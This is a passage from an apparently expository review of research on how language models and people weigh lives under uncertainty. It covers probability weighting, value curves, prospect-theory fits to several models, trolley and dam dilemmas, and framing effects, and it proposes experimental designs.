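If a model offers £2 million to save 200 of 250 people and £1 million to save 200 of 250,000, β is ln(2)/ln(1,000), or 0.1. The last row is a check, because its elasticity should equal α + β. If a question leaves out the number at risk and the model assumes a fixed one, the exponent of the fitted value curve is also α + β, which overstates the model's sensitivity to the number saved.

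Researchers should show each programme alone in some conversations and beside another in others. When two programmes appear together, researchers can fix one at 200 saved out of 250 and raise the number saved out of 250,000 in the other until the model picks each equally often, balancing the order in which the options appear. If that happens at 400, the model treats the higher share as making up for 200 fewer lives saved, and β is about a ninth of α.

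A researcher can test whether the model infers effectiveness from a high share by stating in half of the prompts that both programmes cost the same and that an independent audit has confirmed how many people each will save. If β falls to zero in those prompts, the model was making that inference. If it doesn't, the researcher can describe the same project relative to a street, a city and a country, as Jenni and Loewenstein did, to see whether changing the reference group alone changes the payment. The researcher can also state the percentage saved in only some of the prompts, since this difference may explain why the refugee-camp results conflict.

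Tests should use new scenarios and numbers. Models' training data probably includes the example of camps of 11,000 and 250,000 refugees, along with the explanation of why the size of the camp shouldn't matter. A model may therefore repeat that explanation but fail to apply it to an unfamiliar case.

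## Combining the chance of harm with its size

The rescue programmes in the last section saved a stated number of people for certain, but most real dangers have a probability as well as a size. Suppose a dam above a town may burst. An engineer can relieve the pressure by opening a gate, which will certainly drown one person downstream. If the engineer leaves the gate shut, the dam has probability p of bursting and killing n people.

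### Three rules for the same dilemma

Under the linear benchmark, the engineer multiplies the chance of death, p, by the number of people in danger, n. If the gate stays shut, p × n people die on average, so the engineer opens it when p × n is more than 1, or more than λ if killing carries the extra weight λ described earlier. Another engineer might score the chance and the number separately and add the scores. Others might consider only the number of people in danger, or only the chance that they die.

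The table shows when the gate opens under each rule. The multiplying rule uses a λ of 1. Under the adding rule, the gate opens when p plus a quarter of log₁₀(n) is more than 1. Under the number-only rule, it opens for 100 people or more, and under the chance-only rule, it opens when the chance of harm is 50 per cent or more.

| Chance of bursting | People in danger | Expected deaths | Multiply | Add | Number only | Chance only |
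|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5 | 0.000005 | No | No | No | No |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.001 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | No | No | No | No |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
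| 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every rule gives the same answer in four of the nine rows, so those questions can't be used to tell which rule a chooser follows. Multiplying and adding give different answers only in the rows with a one-in-a-million danger to 100,000 people and a 10 per cent danger to 1,000. Adding also has an absurd consequence. With more than 10,000 people, the number alone takes the total above 1, so the engineer would drown someone to prevent a flood that had no chance of happening. Multiplying avoids this because the result is zero whenever the chance is zero.

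Adding isn't always a different rule, though. Because ln(p) + ln(n) = ln(pn), an engineer who adds the logarithms is really multiplying.

The cut-offs in the table are arbitrary, and a researcher doesn't know a real chooser's cut-off in advance. The researcher can get round this by lowering the chance of harm while keeping the expected number of deaths fixed, going from 10 certain deaths to a 10 per cent chance of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. An engineer who multiplies and counts every life the same gives one answer to all three, whatever the cut-off. An engineer with a curved value function also multiplies, but may give different answers. On the square-root curve, p × √n falls from 3.2 to 1 to 0.32, so the danger seems to that engineer to shrink.

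### Expected lives in the brain

In the best-known human experiment on this question, Shenhav and Greene (2010) scanned people's brains while asking them how acceptable it was to sacrifice one life to save a larger group. The study, *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, varied the size of the group and its chance of dying if nobody acted. The Harvard Gazette's *Major moral decisions use general-purpose brain circuits to manage uncertainty* (2010) reports that there were 34 participants, but describes the uncertainty as a rescue that might fail.

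The participants' judgments depended on the number of people they could save and the chance of death, though some participants were more sensitive to that chance than others. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked the expected number of lives, as did activity in the ventral striatum, a deeper structure involved in reward. Activity in the right anterior insula tracked only the chance of death. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum play a similar role when people choose between foods or sums of money, so Shenhav and Greene conclude that people make decisions about others' lives using general brain systems for valuing things.

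A brain signal that tracks the product p × n is hard to distinguish from one that tracks a sum of the two. For example, if four chances run from 25 to 100 per cent and four group sizes from 10 to 40, both in equal steps, the product correlates at 0.95 across the 16 combinations with the sum of the chance and the group size (as a fraction of 40). Shenhav and Greene describe the first two regions as specifically sensitive to expected lives, which is a stronger claim than a correlation with the product. Even if a region tracks the product, it may not determine the choice.

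Greene and Young (2020) suggest that this machinery may also explain diminishing sensitivity to lives. The machinery evolved to value things like food, which an animal needs less the more it has eaten, and it may likewise value the hundredth life saved less than the first. This is a guess about evolution, and an inherited way of valuing food wouldn't explain why Olivola and Sagara could change people's judgments by changing the death tolls they had in mind.

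People also use both quantities when their own lives are at risk. In *Neural underpinnings of ethical decisions in life and death dilemmas*, firefighters and untrained volunteers decided whether to enter a burning house based on the chance of collapse and the number of victims inside. They took longer to decide when they chose to stay out.

### Uncertain trolley problems

Shenhav and Greene's participants chose whom to help, which is closer to the flood rescue than to the dam. Killing someone to remove an uncertain danger may feel different. In *Moral Hindsight*, Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer (2017) found that people judged an action more permissible when its harmful side effects were uncertain than when they knew the harm had occurred, and more permissible still when they knew it hadn't. Any rule that gives some weight to the chance of harm predicts this order, so the result can't show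 whether people multiply that chance by the size of the harm.

*Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test. Participants read about Bob, who could stop a missile from hitting a house by firing a rocket that would endanger people in a field. In one experiment, with 603 participants, the rocket was certain to kill, and the missile's chance of hitting the house ranged from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. As that chance fell, the number of people in the house rose, which kept the expected number of lives saved the same. For example, Bob could kill one person to save five from certain death, or to save 500 from a 1 per cent chance of death. In another experiment, with 616 participants, the missile was certain to hit, and the chance that the rocket would kill anyone varied in the same way.

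| Stated chance | Support when the danger is uncertain | Support when the killing is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | about 77% |
| 50% | 68% | 78% |
| 20% | 66% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% | 74% |
| 1% | 40% | 83% |

Someone who multiplies the chance of harm by the number of lives, and counts every life equally, would give the same answer all the way down each column. The last column fits that prediction well, since people treated a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 much like the certain killing of one. The middle column doesn't fit, because support more than halved while the expected number of lives stayed the same.

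When the danger was uncertain, people also hardly responded to the number they could save. With one person killed in each case, multiplying the number saved by 2.5 raised support only from 68 to 71 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the danger was certain and only the killing was in doubt, the same increase raised support from 74 to 88 per cent.

Diminishing sensitivity could explain the fall in the middle column, but not why support barely moved in the last column. On the square-root curve, a 1 per cent chance of saving 500 people has a tenth of the value of saving five for certain. The same curve makes a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people a tenth as bad as killing one for certain, so support in the last column should have risen steeply. Explanations on which people treat a 1 per cent chance as zero, or simply give the chance more weight than the number of people,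 fail for the same reason.

People therefore seem to handle the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, which leaves a rescuer free to prefer a certain benefit to an uncertain one. This explanation fits the asymmetry but doesn't predict how far support should fall. Each participant judged only one scenario, so the results can't show whether someone who judged the whole series would follow the same pattern.

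In earlier experiments, people didn't always multiply the number of people an action might kill by their chance of dying, either. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, described a plan that would certainly save two people but raise four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. That increase adds one expected death whatever the starting risk. On a scale from −5 (should not act) to 5 (should act), the average answer was 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 per cent, 1.19 from 25 to 50, 0.89 from 50 to 75, and −0.55 from 75 to 100.

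The two papers are consistent if people multiply the chance of harm by the number of people at risk when that risk starts from zero, but don't fully subtract the risk that bystanders already faced. For example, a plan that saves two people but raises four bystanders' risk of death from 75 to 100 per cent can look like killing four to save two, even though on average three of the four would have died anyway.

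People did not show this pattern when the plan reduced a group's risk by the same amount, or in matching questions about money. The pattern grew stronger when people compared the plans side by side. Such comparisons often expose mistakes about numbers, so the stronger pattern suggests that many people endorse the difference.

### When people replace the stated chances

All these results depend on the assumption that people believe the probabilities they are given. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018) reports seven studies, with 968 participants, in which people often did not. Even when told that an action would definitely have a particular result, they substituted their own estimates of how likely that result was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments.

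This affects even standard trolley problems. Suppose a dilemma says that pushing a stranger off a footbridge will stop the trolley and save five people, but the reader thinks a body has only a 15 per cent chance of stopping it. The push would then save 0.75 lives on average and kill one person. A reader who cares only about minimising expected deaths will refuse to push, and a researcher will record the refusal as deontological. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, therefore advise researchers to take participants' beliefs about the outcomes into account.

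A follow-up, *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, asked participants for four estimates in each of 18 dilemmas. They estimated how likely the five were to survive and the one to die if the chooser killed the one, and how likely the five were to die and the one to survive if the chooser did nothing. A researcher can use these estimates to calculate the expected number of lives each person thought were at stake and compare it with that person's choice.

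Asking language models the same questions would be useful. Most of the models that Singh and colleagues tested would pull the lever but not push, which could be because they treat a push as less likely to work. Researchers should ask for the estimates and the moral choice in separate conversations, since a model that has just refused might lower its estimates to match.

### Lotteries in the utility experiments

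Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models combine chances and values consistently. They wrote lotteries such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of $0, and had each model choose between outcomes in the usual one-letter format. Fitting the choices gave the lottery a utility of its own, U(L). The *expected utility property* holds if that figure equals the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

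U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

Suppose $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0. Under expected utility, a lottery with an even chance of each has a utility of 0.5, so if a model's choices imply a utility of 0.7, the error is 0.2. The average error was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many smaller open ones, are now old.

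The researchers also tested events with no stated probabilities. If a model's preferences are consistent, the utility it assigns to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The gap between the two again shrank as models' test scores rose, with a correlation of −0.68. The prompts gave no percentages, so these models were not just doing arithmetic on stated numbers.

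In a related experiment, models' utilities for steps such as working hard for a promotion made sense when the chances of success were realistic but not when they were unrealistic. Models, like people, may rely on their own sense of what is likely, which would matter in a dilemma that states unrealistic chances.

We can learn little from these results about how models weigh lives. The main set of outcomes included receiving a kayak or $500,000, a government shutdown, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The average error across such a mixture can be small even if the model handles deaths badly. A fifty-fifty lottery is also an easy case, because a model that ignored the stated chances and took the midpoint of the two utilities would pass.

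A model could score perfectly on lotteries about lives without valuing them by the expected number of people saved. The table compares four value functions that all satisfy the expected utility property exactly. For each one, it gives the number of people saved for certain that would be as good as a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of saving 10 people and a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

| Value function | Equally good number saved for certain |
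|---|---|
| Linear | 505 |
| Power, n^0.88 | 464 |
| Power, n^0.5 | about 300 |
| Logarithmic | 100 |

The logarithmic chooser combines chances and utilities correctly, but it would accept saving 100 people for certain instead of an expected 505. It couldn't assess a lottery that might save nobody, because its utility curve has no finite value at zero lives saved.

Lotteries about lives could also show whether a model values each further life less or values every life the same, with noise that multiplies the value. The fitted curves left this open. For a model with a slope of 0.3, this lottery would have a fitted utility of about 1.38 under the first explanation, the same as saving 100 people, and about 1.87 under the second, the same as saving 505. The expected utility results favour the first explanation for outcomes in general, since the fitted utility of a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted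 average of its outcomes' utilities as models improved, but they don't show whether this holds for lives.

### A direct test with lives

A direct test would put the dam dilemma to a model and vary the chance and the number separately. The rows of the first table on which the rules disagree are a sensible start. Researchers should add a series with a fixed product that reaches very small chances:

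| Chance | Deaths if the dam bursts | Expected deaths | Value on a linear curve | Value on a square-root curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 10 | 10 | 0.003 |

A model that considers only the number will become more willing to drown the one person further down the table, and a model that considers only the chance will become less willing. A model that multiplies the two will also become less willing if it counts each additional life for less or gives small chances too little weight. Detecting the underweighting of small chances requires a separate estimate of the model's probability weights. Repeating the series without a killing, so that the ship can rescue either one person in certain danger or a larger group in uncertain danger, would show how much of the result depends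 on an objection to killing.

Refusing at the bottom of the table may be defensible. Someone who always maximizes expected lives saved must also kill one person to remove a one-in-a-billion danger to ten billion people. A reasonable objection is that nobody can estimate such a small chance well enough to justify killing someone. But a model might also refuse because it ignores how many people are at risk, so researchers should also ask it to choose between two certain death tolls of the same sizes.

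### Calculating expected lives and choosing by them

A model that answers "100" when asked for 10 per cent of 1,000 has shown that it can multiply, but it chooses by expected lives only if the product also determines its choice. A model may calculate that leaving a gate shut would lead to 100 expected deaths and still refuse to open it, because opening it would drown people and the model puts a large extra weight on killing. Another model may be able to work out the product but never do so when making a choice. A model that answers with a single letter might choose in line with expected lives without writing any calculation.

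To find out which of these is happening, researchers could give the model one version of a dilemma without further instructions and another that asks it to calculate the expected deaths first. If its choices follow expected deaths only after the calculation, the model can use that figure but doesn't do so unprompted. But the request also hints at what the researcher thinks is important, as Raiyan's utilitarian prompt probably did. A third version could ask for the worst possible death toll first. If the model then chooses by the death toll alone, its answers follow whichever figure it has just produced.

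## Estimating how models weight probabilities

A model that refuses to act on a small chance of many deaths, as in the dam dilemma, may be giving that chance too little weight. The *probability-weighting function* w(p) is the weight that a chooser's decisions imply for a stated probability p. A chooser who takes probabilities at face value has w(p) = p. Several studies have fitted this function to language models' choices about money, but none appears to have fitted it to their choices about lives.

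### The human curve

Most of these studies use a formula that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the formula gives w(p) = p. If γ is somewhat below 1, the formula overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 1 per cent chance counts as 5.5 per cent, a 50 per cent chance as 42 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 71 per cent. The same fits gave the standard exponent of 0.88 for the value function and a *loss-aversion coefficient* of 2.25, which means a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

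The data came from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and series of sure amounts. The point where a student switched between the gamble and the sure amounts gave the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount the student considered as good as the gamble. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 per cent chance at $78.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that estimating such a complex model is "problematic" and trusted the general pattern more than the numbers. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn later reanalysed the same data with a more flexible method and found weaker probability weighting. The figure of 0.61 is therefore a convenient benchmark for comparing models with people, but not a precise measure of how people weight probabilities.

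### One choice with several explanations

Suppose a chooser can either save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving 600 and otherwise save nobody. If saving 600 people has a value of 1 and the exponent is 0.88, saving 200 is worth (1/3)^0.88, or 0.380. With a γ of 0.61, the gamble is worth w(1/3), or 0.336, so the chooser prefers the sure option.

A chooser with a linear value function can make the same choice. This chooser values saving 200 people at 0.333 and, if γ is 0.5, the gamble at 0.297. We therefore can't tell from the choice whether the chooser has a curved value function or gives the chance too little weight. The table gives the certainty equivalents, in lives, of different chances of saving 600 people. It also includes a third chooser, who has a curved value function but weights probabilities at their stated values.

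| Chance of saving 600 | Expected lives | α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 | α = 1, γ = 0.5 | α = 0.88, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 22 | 50 | 3 |
| 10% | 60 | 89 | 119 | 44 |
| One in three | 200 | 174 | 178 | 172 |
| 50% | 300 | 224 | 212 | 273 |
| 90% | 540 | 408 | 356 | 532 |

A one-in-three chance is close to the worst choice for detecting probability weighting, because the human weighting curve gives it almost exactly its true weight. The three choosers are easy to tell apart when the chance is 1 or 90 per cent.

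Changing the number of people at stake in gambles of this kind doesn't help separate the value function from the probability weights. With any power value function, a chance of saving 6,000 people has ten times the certainty equivalent of the same chance of saving 600, whatever the weights. A chooser with a square-root value function who takes probabilities at face value makes the same choices as one with a linear value function who squares every probability.

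These two choosers differ only when both outcomes of a gamble save some people. The square-root chooser values an even chance of saving 100 or 1,000 people the same as saving 433 for certain, while the other values it the same as saving 325 for certain. A good design therefore needs several probabilities and some gambles in which both outcomes save people, but in different numbers. Without such gambles, the researcher can separate the two curves only by assuming that the formula for w(p) is correct.

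### From choices to parameters

To fit both curves to a language model, a researcher first writes a grid of choices. For choices about lives, the grid might combine chances from 1 to 99 per cent with several group sizes, and pair each gamble with a range of guaranteed rescues. The model answers each question many times, with the options in both orders.

For any trial values of α and γ, the researcher can calculate what each option is worth. The logistic choice rule then gives the probability P that the model picks the gamble. If it picked the gamble k times in m answers, that question contributes

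k·ln(P) + (m − k)·ln(1 − P)

to the *log-likelihood*, a score for how well the trial values predict the answers. For example, if a model takes a gamble 7 times in 10, values that predict 70 per cent score −6.1 on that question, and values that predict 40 per cent score −7.9. A program searches for the α, γ and noise s with the highest total score.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) separates ordinary noise from *lapses*, in which the model picks at random regardless of the options, and from a habit of repeating the previous choice. A model that answers at random one time in ten will choose the worse option 5 per cent of the time even on the easiest questions. If a fit leaves out lapses, those errors may distort the estimated value or weighting curve.

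The researcher should also fit a simpler version with α and γ both fixed at 1, in which choices follow expected lives with some noise. The full version always fits at least as well because it has two more parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty for extra parameters, favors the full version only if those two parameters together raise the log-likelihood by more than the natural logarithm of the number of answers, which is about 9 for 9,000 answers. But repeated answers to one prompt aren't fully independent, so it is safer to test whether the full version better predicts answers to new questions.

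Finally, the researcher should check that the method can recover known parameters. To do this, the researcher simulates a chooser with set values, such as an α of 0.88 and a γ of 0.61, runs it on the same grid, and fits its answers. If the fit doesn't return roughly the same values, the grid is too weak to measure a language model's parameters. The check should include choosers with very little noise, because many combinations of α and γ can produce the same perfectly consistent choices.

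### Fits to choices about money

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), an early attempt at these fits, estimated certainty equivalents for 56 gambles. Of the nine models tested, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched between gambles and sure amounts consistently enough to analyse. Neither distorted the probabilities of gains. GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do, but its choices were also less reliable for losses and sometimes contradicted its stated strategy. The measured distortion may therefore partly reflect inconsistent choices.

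Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each. They called a fit reliable if its predictions missed the actual choice rates by no more than 20 percentage points on average and its log-likelihood was at least 10 per cent better than random guessing. Two models failed. Meeting this standard doesn't show that the other five need a weighting curve, because a fit could also do much better than guessing on a model that simply follows expected value.

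*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans in February 2026. The table shows the five reliable fits from Wang and colleagues and selected fits from Ge and colleagues, all for chances stated as numbers.

| Chooser | Fitted by | Value exponent α | Weighting γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, gains | Tversky and Kahneman | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| People | Ge and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.79 |
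| Mistral 7B | Wang and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wang and colleagues | 0.43 | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Wang and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Wang and colleagues | 0.45 | 2.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wang and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ge and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ge and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ge and colleagues | 0.79 | 2.17 |
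| GPT-5.1 | Ge and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Ge and colleagues | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Some of these estimates are hard to believe. A γ of 2.89 would mean that GPT-5 Mini treats a 10 per cent chance as about 0.14 per cent and a 50 per cent chance as 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues told this model to reason but not to calculate expected values, and they turned reasoning off in the open models. The estimates therefore describe how the models behaved without a method they might normally have used.

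Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both studies, with similar values of γ but very different exponents. If its choices about lives followed the parameters from Ge and colleagues, it would treat a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people as equivalent to saving about 190 for certain. With the parameters from Wang and colleagues, the certain number would be about 73.

### Why the fitted numbers are fragile

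The choice rule that Wang and colleagues used has no separate term for noise, which could explain part of the gap. A lower exponent shrinks the differences between options, which makes choices look more random. The fitted exponent therefore reflects a model's noise as well as its value function. Restating every payoff in a smaller unit of currency would also change the fit, even if the model's choices stayed the same.

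Ge and colleagues did estimate noise, but from only three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses:

- a 33 per cent chance of $100 or a 34 per cent chance of $96
- an 80 per cent chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500
- a 10 per cent chance of $7 or a 20 per cent chance of $4

Each of these gambles pays either a single amount or nothing, so only the assumed formula separates the exponent from the weights. The reasoning models also chose very consistently, mostly by expected payoff. The table's values for GPT-5.1, the quite different values for Olmo 3 32B Think, and values of 1 for both α and γ all predict the option with the better expected payoff in all three pairs. A γ of 0.81 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.1 overweights small chances, and a γ of 1.16 is weak evidence that Olmo underweights them.

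Both studies calculated margins of error by simulating answers from the fitted parameters and then refitting the parameters to those answers. When a model is so consistent that the fit predicts nearly certain choices, the simulated sets of answers are almost identical, so the margins can be misleadingly narrow even though other parameters would fit equally well.

Ge and colleagues' results for people show most clearly how much the estimates depend on the model fitted. Their main version of prospect theory, which has separate noise terms for gains and losses, puts α at 0.87 and γ at 0.79. A more standard version, with a loss-aversion coefficient and one noise term, puts them at 0.04 and 0.13 for the same choices. A γ of 0.13 can't be right, because it gives a 1 per cent chance about twice as much weight as an even chance. Ge and colleagues prefer their main version for this kind of reason,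 and advise against reading any of the parameters as precise estimates.

Their comparison of reasoning and conversational models is more reliable because it uses the choices directly. Across all the questions, the choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always maximises expected payoff. The conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5 and depended much more on the order of the options. The correlation for people was only 0.14, though the researchers had picked gambles where people tend to depart from expected value.

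Training in mathematical reasoning seems to make models choose more by expected payoff. Qwen2.5 7B's mathematical version did this far more than its ordinary instruction-trained version. Most models also moved closer to expected payoff when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The prompts asked for both a choice and an explanation, and Ge and colleagues didn't test whether their order mattered.

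### Chances in words and in past records

People often call a real danger "unlikely" or describe how often it has happened, without giving a percentage. Wang and colleagues tested whether models treat words for probability like percentages. They first had each model choose between a stated percentage chance of winning a prize and a chance described by one of 14 phrases, such as "somewhat unlikely" or "highly likely". They took the percentage at which the model was indifferent between the two as the phrase's numerical meaning for that model. They then repeated the lotteries with phrases in place of percentages.

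The value exponents stayed fairly stable for most models, but γ and loss aversion shifted more, and γ usually rose. The estimates were more stable for larger models, though not completely. Part of the shift may arise because the researchers rescaled each pair of chances to add up to 100 per cent. Two phrases that a model treated as 30 and 90 per cent would become 25 and 75 per cent, and the model might not make the same adjustment.

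Ge and colleagues replaced the percentages with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The conversational models then relied much less on expected payoff and chose more like people, while the leading reasoning models changed less. Some of the change is probably sampling error. Twenty outcomes are too few to distinguish a 33 per cent chance from a 34 per cent chance, and an outcome with a 10 per cent chance has about a one-in-eight probability of never appearing in a list of that length. Even so, a model that handles "a 10 per cent chance of flooding" well may not do equally well with a list of the years in which a river flooded.

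### Loss aversion in 2026 models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also tested how models choose between sure amounts and gambles, with stakes of up to £12. Five of the nine models tested in June 2026, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower one. Llama 4 Maverick mostly avoided gambling, taking the gamble 32 per cent of the time in the first case and 23 per cent in the second.

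The fitted loss-aversion coefficients were around 1, ranging from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the human figure of 2.25. These models gave potential losses little or no extra weight when a gamble combined them with gains. This result concerns real gains and losses of money and doesn't show how models respond when the same number of deaths is worded as a gain or a loss.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about probability weighting, because every gamble had even chances. At most, it can show the weight given to a 50 per cent chance, which is one point on the weighting curve. Most of the models chose the sure amount when both options had the same expected value. A curved value function would explain this, and so would giving an even chance less than half the weight. A model might also follow expected value exactly and break ties in favour of safety. Unlike a model that fits either of the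 other explanations, it would take the gamble as soon as its expected value was slightly higher than the sure amount.

A model can also avoid risk without weighting probabilities wrongly. Buchanan and Foster fitted models' investment choices with a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from a portfolio's average return. Every model they tested had a positive penalty, so all of them were risk averse, but the formula contains no probability weighting curve.

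### From money to lives

No published fit shows whether a model weights probabilities the same way for money as for saving lives. Two papers come closest. *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to choices between travel routes, but its models were simulating human travellers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured certainty equivalents for gambles in different units, including some with computing resources at stake. It summarised each gamble with a *risk premium*, which measures how far the certainty equivalent departs from the expected value. This premium combines the effects of how the model values outcomes and how it weights probabilities.

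The consistency of reasoning models seems the result most likely to carry over from money to lives, because multiplying 10 per cent by 1,000 is equally easy whether the 1,000 are dollars or people. But a model that can calculate the expected value may not base its choice on it. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), five models' willingness to take risks depended on the scenario, which is a reason to expect differences between money and lives even when the numbers match.

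People give the probabilities of losses less weight when lives are at stake than when public money is, and they are more loss averse. In *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, participants chose between methods of rescuing victims of fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. Most underweighted the chance of a bad outcome, whether it was small or large, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's curve for monetary losses gives a 1 per cent chance a weight of 4 per cent. Most also gave each further death more weight than the one before, which is the opposite of diminishing sensitivity. The standard human parameters would therefore produce the wrong curves for both probabilities and numbers of deaths in these choices.

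One popular explanation for such differences is that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* proposed that when an outcome stirs emotion, people respond sharply to the difference between impossible and possible, or between likely and certain, but less to differences among the chances in between. If so, γ should be lower for lives than for money. However, FORRT lists one replication, from 2018, which found a small difference in the opposite direction. The size of the stakes may matter too. Krawczyk (2015), in *Probability weighting in different domains*, found that people weighted chances of winning money almost linearly when the stakes were high. Fits based on a few pounds may therefore exaggerate the distortion in choices with higher stakes, even when those stakes are still money.

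A fit to choices about lives may also need a more flexible weighting curve. Prelec's function, w(p) = e^(−h(−ln p)^b), has separate parameters for the curve's height (h) and bend (b), so it can describe someone who underweights every chance by a similar proportion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted a Prelec function to reasoning models' choices about money, and reported that the exponent of the value function (α) fell below 1 when the researchers steered models towards fear. But if a gamble offers only a prize or nothing, its certainty equivalent depends on h and α only through the ratio h/α, so a higher h would have the same effect as a lower α. An experiment on lives would need gambles that save some people whatever the outcome to tell whether fear changes the value models place on lives or the weight they give to probabilities.

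The most informative experiment would give the same model two versions of one grid, one with numbers of people and the other with sums of public money, with the same probabilities, numbers and order of options. If only α differed between the two fits, the model would value lives and money differently but weight probabilities the same way, and researchers could reuse weights from the many existing money tasks. If γ also differed, they would have to estimate the weights separately for lives.

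## Lives saved or lives lost

To separate value functions from probability weights, the last section used a choice between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving 600. That choice comes from a famous experiment on wording. People tend to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as deaths, and so do many language models. A value function fitted to choices about lives saved may therefore not describe a model's choices about lives lost.

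### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about two programmes described by the number of people they would save, while another group of 155 read about the same programmes described by the number who would die.

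| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

*Gain-loss framing* means describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Tversky and Kahneman explain its effect with a *reference point*, the outcome that a chooser treats as neutral. The "lives saved" wording prompts people to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain. The "lives lost" wording prompts them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. The value function flattens in both directions from the reference point, so each additional survivor or death changes the value less than the one before.

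The human exponent of 0.88 is enough to produce the reversal, even if people weigh the probabilities exactly as stated. As in the last section, saving 200 people is worth 0.38 times as much as saving all 600, which is more than the gamble's 0.33. If losing 600 has a value of −1, losing 400 has a value of −(2/3)^0.88, or −0.70, which is worse than the gamble's −0.67. Loss aversion doesn't affect either choice, because it multiplies both losses by the same number.

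The curve has this effect only if the reference point moves with the wording. Someone who always counted survivors would take the certain option under both wordings, and someone who always counted deaths would gamble under both.

### Whether the reversal costs lives

Both programmes save 200 people on average, so they tie on the linear benchmark. Someone who counts every life the same could let the wording decide between them without losing more lives on average. But people's preference for gambling with losses can persist even when the gamble loses more lives on average. In another question about an epidemic, most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80 per cent chance of losing 100, which is an average loss of 80.

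The reversal can also make a pair of decisions clearly worse. On the 0.88 curve, a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people is as good as saving 172 for certain when the outcomes are described as survivors, and about 222 when they are described as deaths. Suppose an official whose choices follow this curve faces two such outbreaks. In the first, the certain option would save 175 people and is described only in terms of survivors. In the second, it would save 220 and is described only in terms of the 380 deaths. The official takes the certain option in the first outbreak and gambles in the second. Doing the opposite would have involved the same gamble, and the certain option would have saved 45 more people.

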